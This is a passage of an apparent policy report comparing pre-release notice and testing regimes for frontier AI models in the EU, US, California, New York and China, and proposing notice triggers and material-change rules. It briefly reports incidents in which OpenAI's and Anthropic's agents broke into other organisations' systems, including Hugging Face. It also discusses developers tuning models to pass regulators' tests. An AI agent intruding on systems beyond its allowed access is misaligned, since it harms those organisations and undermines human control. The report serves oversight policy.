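The Code's guidance on evaluation time gives the AI Office no testing window. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own risk assessment, which signatories to the Code must complete in full before they put a model on the EU market. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, and if it finds they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that the Code's safety chapter goes well beyond current industry practice, and a company that took it seriously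 could delay a launch as a result.

The Commission can still intervene in individual cases. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to developers with turnover above €500 million. A developer can be fined for refusing a request for information even if it has broken no other rule, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

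It could perhaps use the last of these powers to stop a dangerous model from launching in the EU, but it would have to learn of the danger, build a case and act before the launch. If it does nothing, the developer may launch. A merger may also go ahead if the authority misses its deadline, but merger rules guarantee the authority time to review the deal first, while the AI Act guarantees no such time before a model's launch.

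The Commission seems to believe that it can demand access to an unreleased model. Its guidelines mention requests for access throughout a model's life, which it considers to start with the main pre-training run. The law is less clear, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer could rely on that exclusion to refuse access to a checkpoint. The Commission could reply that a duty to notify before training ends makes no sense if the Act doesn't cover models until launch. That argument is stronger than the developer's on notification, but a court might not extend it to every power of inspection.

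### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year, which gave it time to prepare. It expected any company already training or planning a systemic-risk model to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the EU market by that date have until August 2027 to comply fully.

It is unclear how many notifications followed. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says only in general terms that the AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers in the first year. It does not name any notified models or say how far ahead of launch their developers notified the AI Office.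 The AI Office intends to keep using these dialogues first and to turn to formal powers when dialogue is not enough.

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had backed a call for 100 people in the AI safety unit and cited AISI's recruitment as a model. AISI has a larger team but lacks the EU's legal power.

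The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported letters to more than 30 companies but dated them 1 September. The August date is more likely to be right because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and saw the process first-hand.

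The EU found model access harder to get than documentation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that a US export order in June had cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, from Anthropic's Mythos. By 10 September ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the negotiations took five months and that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

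ENISA is separate from the AI Office and negotiated its access to Mythos 5, so this did not test the AI Office's new powers. But European officials had known about Mythos for months before ENISA could test Mythos 5. If a developer offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, it may never put the model on the EU market, in which case the Act's deadline for a model report would never arrive.

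After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The Commission hardened its tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

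In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The requests concerned incidents in which the companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had already received documents that the companies supplied voluntarily but found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The outcome could affect pre-release testing, since a reading that excluded models still under test would also weaken the Commission's claim to inspect them.

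The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not change the notification duty. The European Commission's amended text of Article 52 shows no change to the two-week limit or to the procedure for contesting a classification. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

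### Early warning without a launch date

The EU trigger comes early and is hard to miss. Complying takes little effort because a developer already needs a compute estimate to plan the training run. In the example, the Commission has at least 166 days to prepare. Before the model exists, it could agree security terms, adapt its tests and recruit participants for a human study, all of which would otherwise take up time in the final weeks.

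But testers also need to know when to be ready. The illustrative evaluation of a major new model took 32 working days with every test starting at once, and an authority with a small team cannot keep its experts free for half a year in case a release candidate appears. The launch in the example could slip from day 150 to day 240, or the company could bring it forward to day 120 because of a rival's announcement. Article 52 would not require the developer to report either change, and the long notice period includes no guaranteed testing window.

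The AI Office could close much of this gap by requesting the planned release date when a notification arrives, asking the developer to report changes, and arranging access to a checkpoint and later to the release candidate. The guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, and some developers may already share their plans this way. This would put the AI Office in a similar position to AISI, except that it can back its requests with a fine. It would still have to ask for the date and follow up regularly, because release plans can change within a couple of months.

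The number of notifications could also become a problem. In February, the Commission's internal priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later, the Commission had still not committed to raising the threshold, although tens of models were likely to cross it in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Code's chairs warned of estimates that hundreds would cross it within a few years. If 50 notifications arrive in a year and five concern frontier models, officials can rank them by compute, but a distilled or unusually efficient model could rank low or not appear at all. To know which models to test, officials would need to ask about capabilities, which developers do not have to mention in an uncontested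 notification.

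## Notice and review windows in the United States and China

The US federal government takes almost the opposite approach to the EU. It invites developers to share a model in the weeks before release, though they may decline, and it does not ask for early notice of a training run. California and New York have binding laws on frontier models, but these deal mainly with publishing safety information and reporting accidents. China requires companies to clear a public AI service with the authorities before launch, largely to control the content it produces.

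### What the June 2026 order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines only by their hacking ability. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for the label. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute threshold and does not mention biological or chemical weapons, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

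The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered and give the government access to a covered model. The developer can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The order provides for government access for "a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", though news reports usually describe the window as 30 days before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three would be within the terms. The period also ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave a model to the government on 1 March, to its partners on 31 March and to the public on 1 May, officials would have had it for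 30 days before the partners did and 61 days before general release. The order does not explain how to count the period if there is no partner stage.

Thirty calendar days include about 20 to 22 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. In the earlier example of a major new model, set-up, reporting, fixes and retesting took 17 working days, which would leave three to five for testing. A partner preview eases the time pressure somewhat, because the developer can keep fixing faults while only selected organisations have the model.

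The order refers to access for "the Federal Government" without naming a receiving agency. It requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. It creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

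The relevant section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot base a licensing scheme on that section, but they keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the section as an explicit prohibition on creating such a requirement, which is broader than its wording.

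### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Staff went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not intend to publish it, and CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

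Public knowledge of the framework's terms comes mostly from unnamed people who took part in those meetings or were briefed on them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Axios does not specify whose employees. If the limits cover the developer's own staff, they would restrict internal use of the model, which the order does not mention. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

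Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This timing suits tests of safeguards but leaves little time to fix serious problems. Asking for an early checkpoint as well would allow more time for fixes while keeping the later tests.

The exclusion of open-weight models is better supported than most of these details, because Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported that the White House had told major developers about it. The order itself does not exclude them. The exclusion fits the administration's wish for worldwide adoption of American open models, but it makes little sense as a safety measure. Developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models.

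The administration has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and hostile governments could learn what American officials can detect. That case does not extend to the definition of a covered model or the timetable for a review, which new companies need in order to plan their launches. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

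Critics have also questioned how voluntary the arrangement is. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had called it a "de facto licensing regime". Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. He argued that a developer can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label of covered frontier model, which the NSA assigns using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest.

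Koopman is right about the text, though the label by itself imposes no duty. The NSA cannot run its benchmark on an unreleased model unless someone gives it the model, so before release the developer's consent still matters at both the first step and the second. The label would have more force after launch, when officials can use the model like anyone else and might rely on the benchmark result to justify another measure.

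### The NSA and the Commerce Department's testers

Before the order, the US already had a testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the American counterpart of AISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, and other developers have since joined. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-deployment evaluations, including some on models that developers had not released.

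The order does not give CAISI a named role. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency design the framework, while the Commerce Department need only be consulted, through CAISI's parent institute. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) had cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. In June, Republican Senator Budd wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) does not treat the reports as established. If the reports are correct, the public has lost a source of test results just as the main testing work moved to an agency that classifies its benchmark.

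The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models". He did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had given it an unreleased system. Defense One pointed out that "access" could range from a security test to the agency's own use of a model on classified networks. A separate directive in June required national security agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

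The NSA has an interest in using the models it assesses. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. That interest gives the NSA good reason to study a model's hacking ability closely, but less reason to want the ability removed. The order's limits on use are meant to address such conflicts of interest, but only the participants can read how the framework applies them.

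The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as taking part in the process. This could mean attending the meetings, so the list does not show that any company has handed over a model. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before AISI did. That request is firmer evidence that pre-release reviews were happening, but the reports of it did not give the length of the reviews.

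### Holds on release outside the framework

The strongest federal interventions of 2026 fell outside the framework. In June, export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had already released. The controls also cut off the government's own testers. Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that the NSA was among the users affected, and that the administration first restored Mythos 5 to about 100 selected organisations. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Officials had in effect reviewed the model while it was off the market, with no fixed time limit and no published test for it to pass.

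OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 was closer to a standstill before release. Fortune (2026) reported that, at the administration's request, the company limited access to the model in late June to government-approved partners. The public release followed in July. No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. The US government has considerable leverage over developers based in the country, so calling the arrangement voluntary understates its influence. Officials can use that leverage inconsistently, and developers have no deadline after which they can safely release a model.

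The administration has since added safety commitments, but none on advance notice. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a four-point accord on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

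On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed dates for five commitments. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", which would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments sets a date by which a company must tell the government about a coming model.

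### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before or when they deploy a new frontier model, a transparency report with summaries of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

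California lets a developer publish the report "at the same time" as it deploys the model, so the report can appear on launch day. The state defines deployment as making a model available to any third party, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. This definition has one advantage over a rule tied to general release, because a customer preview would count as deployment and the report would be due when the preview began.

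One requirement in SB 53 could give California earlier warning of a new model. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. A summary could reveal that a developer was using a powerful unreleased model internally. But it need not include a release date, and a developer could finish, use and launch a model between two summaries. The office has no right to test the model or delay its release.

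Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each breach can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator, compared with the usual 15 days in California. Like SB 53, the Act requires developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a model, so it does not give the regulator advance notice.

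Both laws face federal pressure. The December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), set out to limit state regulation of AI, partly through lawsuits, and Lathrop GPM, a law firm, treats the June order as a continuation of the same policy. Pillsbury, another law firm, reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that a bipartisan draft bill in June would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse by the end of September. A successful federal challenge would remove useful information about developers' safety work, but it would not reduce advance warning of releases, because the state laws do not guarantee any.

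### Filing before launch in China

China's is the only one of these regimes that normally requires the authorities' agreement before a launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials interpret these criteria broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

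Offering a service to the public therefore triggers the filing requirement, regardless of the model's computing power or capability. A small chatbot can require a filing, while a far more powerful model that a company uses only internally does not.

The company first tests the service against an official standard, or hires someone to do it. It then applies to the cyberspace office of its province with the assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also supplies accounts so officials can try the service. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, for a second review. A successful applicant gets a filing number and can open the service to the public. A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed this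 process usually needs only a simpler local registration.

China's older rules on algorithms allow a company to file up to ten working days after it starts a service, and give the regulator 30 working days to deal with complete papers. For generative AI, the regulator has in practice turned the filing into an approval. The full process has no fixed time limit, and practitioners commonly estimate three to six months, much of it spent answering questions and resubmitting papers. Merger control has the same weakness where the law sets no limit on the time before a filing is complete.

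Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, as part of the first group of approvals. The wait lasted more than five months partly because the rules did not yet exist in March, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical case takes now. The regulator had approved 302 services by the end of 2024, so the process can handle many applications, but the total does not show how closely each one is examined.

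The assessment focuses on content. A 2024 technical document, whose approach has been part of a national standard since November 2025, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values" and including incitement to subvert the state. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

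The document tells companies to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that deceive people, but it sets no pass mark for any of these risks. A service could therefore pass every numerical test and still be able to break into a hospital's network.

The Measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore publish a model's weights for foreign users without waiting for approval of a domestic chatbot. China's waiting period does little to slow these releases, which particularly worried the Commons business committee.

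### Four designs compared

The table sets out each regime's position on the four points that matter most for testing before release.

| Regime | Compulsory? | Notice before release | Testing access | Standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | No | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, with no minimum | If the developer agrees | None in the order, but officials have asked for delays |
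| California, SB 53 | Yes | None guaranteed; report due by deployment | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | None guaranteed; report due by deployment | None | None |
| China, public generative AI services | Yes | No fixed period; commonly three to six months from application to approval | Officials test the service through accounts | Yes, in practice |

China shows that a government can make developers wait and give officials working access while they do. But China has more control over its domestic market than Britain does. Its reviewers also mostly check something that automated question sets can measure fairly quickly, so the length of the Chinese process is a poor guide to how long a test for dangerous capabilities should take.

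The American order is closer to what AISI does, because it targets dangerous capabilities and gives testers access to the model itself. It works without a notification duty mainly because the developers are nearby, already talk to the government and have reason to fear its other powers. Britain could adopt the same 30-day window, but it could not reproduce the conditions that make American developers likely to offer it.

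## What event should start the notice period

The EU, American and Chinese regimes each start from a different event, and a British law would need its own trigger. The main candidates are planned training compute, a measured capability, a fixed release date, first use by anyone outside the developer, large-scale internal use, and publication of the weights.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds of this kind as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what anyone can measure. The event that starts the notice period must also come early enough to be useful, and the events that outsiders can see most easily tend to come too late.

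### Six triggers compared

The table uses the model from the EU example, which trains for 90 days from day 0 and launches on day 150. The compute plan and launch dates come from that example, and the other dates are illustrative.

| Event | Who can observe it | Day | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer plans to exceed a compute threshold | Developer; its cloud company, in part | −30 | 180 |
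| Test result exceeds a capability threshold | Developer; any outside testers it has let in | 105 | 45 |
| Large-scale internal use begins | Developer's staff | 110 | 40 |
| Managers fix the release date | Managers; partners preparing for the launch | 125 | 25 |
| First outsider uses the model | Developer and chosen customers | 136 | 14 |
| Developer publishes the weights | Everyone | 150 | 0 |

Only a trigger based on compute gives officials months of warning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as the main trigger because it is objective and allows early intervention, but concedes that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. The figures also come from developers, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check them. Cloud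 companies could report large chip reservations, which would help to expose a customer's hidden training run but not one in a developer's own data centre.

A developer can also keep a model under a compute threshold without making it much less capable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that enlarging an existing model with new parameters saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train one from scratch. It also estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute when the model answers questions can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. The thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) do not count the compute used to answer questions. Ansari considers them useful for identifying models that may be powerful, but inadequate as the whole regime.

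A capability trigger is closer to what testers care about, but the developer sees the result first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later. It must have had the evidence somewhat earlier, but notice given on the day of publication would have left about 11 working days, fewer than the 17 needed for set-up, reporting, fixes and retesting in the example of a major new model.

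A developer could avoid a capability trigger by testing late or making little effort to find the model's full ability. If the law relied on companies' own thresholds, companies could also change those thresholds. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes to developers' safety frameworks, records a company that replaced a promise not to release high-risk models with permission to release them once safeguards had reduced the risk. The company logged that change, but another commitment, to enable external research and government access, disappeared from a framework without any mention in the log. Anthropic (2026) brought three new versions of its framework into force between 29 April and 8 July. Frequent revision can be sensible while the science is changing, but a legal trigger should not depend on a threshold that the regulated company can rewrite. AISI or a minister would have to set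 the threshold, and developers would have to test against it at fixed points in training. Even then, the trigger would miss dangers that nobody has designed a test for.

Internal use matters because companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release (*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026), and some models may never leave the company (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Outsiders can rarely tell when this use begins. California and New York both regulate it, but neither law defines key terms such as "extensively" (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). A developer could call the work research, or spread it across teams so that no single use looked large.

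Counting users would be a poor test of scale, because ten agents that can start training runs may matter more than a thousand employees with a chatbot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) offers a better starting point, defining internally deployed models by their use for "privileged tasks". A statute could list the privileges, such as changing production code, launching training runs or running unsupervised on the open internet. Officials could then check the developer's permission records if they had a legal right to see them.

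Once a company fixes a release date, testers know when they have to finish, but the company can put off fixing it. Managers can call 1 May a "target" for months and approve it on 30 April. The law can prevent disputes over when they really decided by forbidding release until a set time after notification, as merger control does. The release date then marks the end of the notice period.

Starting the notice period at first outside use would cover customer previews, which a rule based on general release misses. First outside use is fairly easy to prove from contracts and access logs, though officials may not see these until later. A developer might describe early customers as testers or research partners, so the law would need to define customers by what they do with the model. For example, a bank that uses an unreleased model to write its software would be a customer even if its contract describes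 it as a tester.

Publication of weights is the most visible event, but starting the notice period there would leave no time for testing. The law should still cover it, because a developer may sell access to a model for a year and then publish the weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. A plan to publish should therefore trigger the duty to notify, even if AISI has already tested the hosted version. No such rule could cover a leak or theft, for which the law could require only an immediate report.

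### An early notice and a later one

No single event provides both early warning and a finished model to test. A law could instead require two notices for each major model.

The early notice would be due before the main training run if the developer expected to cross a compute threshold. A model below the threshold would need one as soon as it passed a capability test set by AISI or received any of the listed internal privileges. The developer would give its compute estimate, when it expected training to end, roughly when it expected to launch, whether it might publish the weights, and any larger model it planned to use to train this one. AISI could use this to reserve staff, prepare tests and ask for a checkpoint.

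The later notice would start the notice period. It would give the release date and identify the release candidate, including the exact version of the weights and the filters, tools and instructions that make up the product. It would count as complete only once testers could log in, and it would be due before the first outside use, including any private preview.

The law should treat postponing a release differently from bringing it forward. If a developer has given notice of a 1 June launch and postpones it to 20 June, a short message is enough. If it wants to launch on 20 May instead, it must still complete the minimum notice period. Otherwise a company could give a distant date and bring the launch forward once testers had made other plans.

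Requiring a notice for each model trained, as well as for each release, would double the paperwork for a company that trained one model and released it once, and developers will object to that. A company that trained two models in a year and made five notifiable releases from them would file seven notices instead of five. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that they can do so only once or twice a year. Those that sell in the EU must already notify the Commission, and AISI could accept a copy of that notification with the extra answers attached.

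A stronger objection is that the early notice would give government staff a list of the industry's training plans, and a leak could help a competitor or a foreign spy. Some of the planned models would also never be completed, because training runs fail. Both are reasons to keep the early notice brief and limit who can read it. But without it, AISI would first hear about a model when the release candidate was ready, and would have to do all its preparation within the notice period.

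### When a changed model needs new notice

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed that changes to a model's capabilities or safeguards should trigger a new assessment. The principle is sound, but almost every update changes one or the other slightly, so the law would have to specify which changes are large enough to require one.

Most existing rules refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without saying how large these are. Kwon and Casper point out that the EU Code lets developers judge for themselves which changes are material to their safety case. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) shows that outsiders can check little about these changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for its service through ten documented releases in 19 months. Of the nine developers in the study, only two clearly flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes,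 and none let outsiders confirm that the model on sale was the one in its published safety tests.

British medicines rules draw the same line by sorting changes to an approved drug by risk. The company can make trivial changes, such as a new business address, and report them afterwards. It must notify the regulator of some larger changes and wait in case the regulator objects, and it needs approval for major ones, such as using the drug for a new disease.

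In aviation, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. American rules for many medical devices require a new filing if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", so the maker cannot wait for proof of harm. Device makers can also agree a plan with the regulator that lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without filing again.

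An AI law could borrow aviation's presumption, the graded duties for medicines and the agreed plans for devices. It would treat a change as material if any of these tests applied:

- **Capability.** The model scores higher by more than a set margin on AISI's tests of dangerous skills, or completes a type of dangerous task that the previous version could not.
- **Safeguards.** Stored attacks succeed more often than before, or the developer removes or relaxes a filter, a monitoring system or training to refuse.
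- **Reach.** The model gains new tools, a much larger budget for each task or a new class of users, or the developer plans to publish its weights.
- **Training.** Further training since the last assessment exceeds 15% of the compute originally used.

The 15% figure comes from Pistillo and Villalobos, who proposed it for deciding when fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold. They used a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. An improvement of 2%, enough to stand out from ordinary variation, then requires

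0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or about 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up. It is a convenient figure because developers record their compute, but it measures general improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The training test should therefore only ever add cases to those that the other three catch.

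The capability margin must allow for chance. Suppose AISI runs 200 tasks and the old version completes 30% of them. The standard error of that score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. If the new version attempts a separate set of 200 similar tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the new version would have to score about nine points higher before chance became an unlikely explanation. Running both versions on the same tasks several times would allow a smaller margin.

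Abraham and Bucknall propose a similar system, with different duties for changes in capability, gradual drift in behaviour and changes to components such as filters. They warn that developers may tune their models to pass whatever tests the rules use. AISI could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by keeping some tests secret and replacing them regularly. It would also need to know which version it was testing. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that it hasn't changed.

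### Hard cases

Suppose a developer previews a model with 20 companies, adds 200 more a month later and then opens it to everyone. The later notice is due before the first 20 companies get the model. To avoid filing three times, the developer could describe all three stages in one notice, with dates and user numbers. AISI could test during the preview and reserve its last checks for general release. Reaching a new class of users would require another notice, so that a preview couldn't grow to a million users without one. If the notice covered only the 20-company preview, the developer would therefore have to file again before opening the model to the public.

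A developer could use a large "teacher" model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to produce a smaller "student" with a tenth of the compute, which would fall below the EU threshold. If the developer released only the student, the public might get most of the teacher's abilities without any notification of the student. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering the student whenever the teacher exceeds the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for models made this way. The tenfold figure comes mostly from small, older models, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite one student that needed 50 times less compute, so the lower threshold could still miss some students. Covering students of large teachers is the better rule. The capability test should apply when a developer trains a student from another company's model and does not know how much compute that model used. If AISI has already assessed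 the teacher, the student may need only a brief check.

A developer that updates its model every fortnight could raise the model's hacking score by three points each time. No single update would exceed a nine-point margin, but after five updates the score would be 15 points higher. AISI should therefore compare each update with the last version it assessed. An agreed plan could let routine updates go ahead immediately, provided the developer ran the specified tests and kept the results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses the US government's own use of AI, supports this kind of graded duty, because requiring a full procedure for every small adjustment would halt deployment.

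**Removal of a safeguard.** A developer may switch off its biology filter because it blocks too many legitimate students. This requires no training and leaves the weights unchanged, so compute measurements and most capability tests would not detect the change, but users could get answers that the filter had blocked. The developer should give notice before making the change. A stricter filter would not need advance notice, but a replacement that blocks some requests and allows others should count as a relaxation until tests show otherwise. If only approved laboratories get the unfiltered version, they are a new class of users, and AISI should assess that arrangement separately.

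When a model first reaches the public through another firm's software, its developer should notify, because it controls the weights and knows them best. The other firm should have a duty only if it makes a material change, such as retraining the model or removing a filter. A host's version can differ from the developer's. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with default content filters that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Hosts can also keep old models available after the developer retires them. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A developer that promises AISI that it will withdraw a model should have to name every host that offers it.

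### What the duty should leave out

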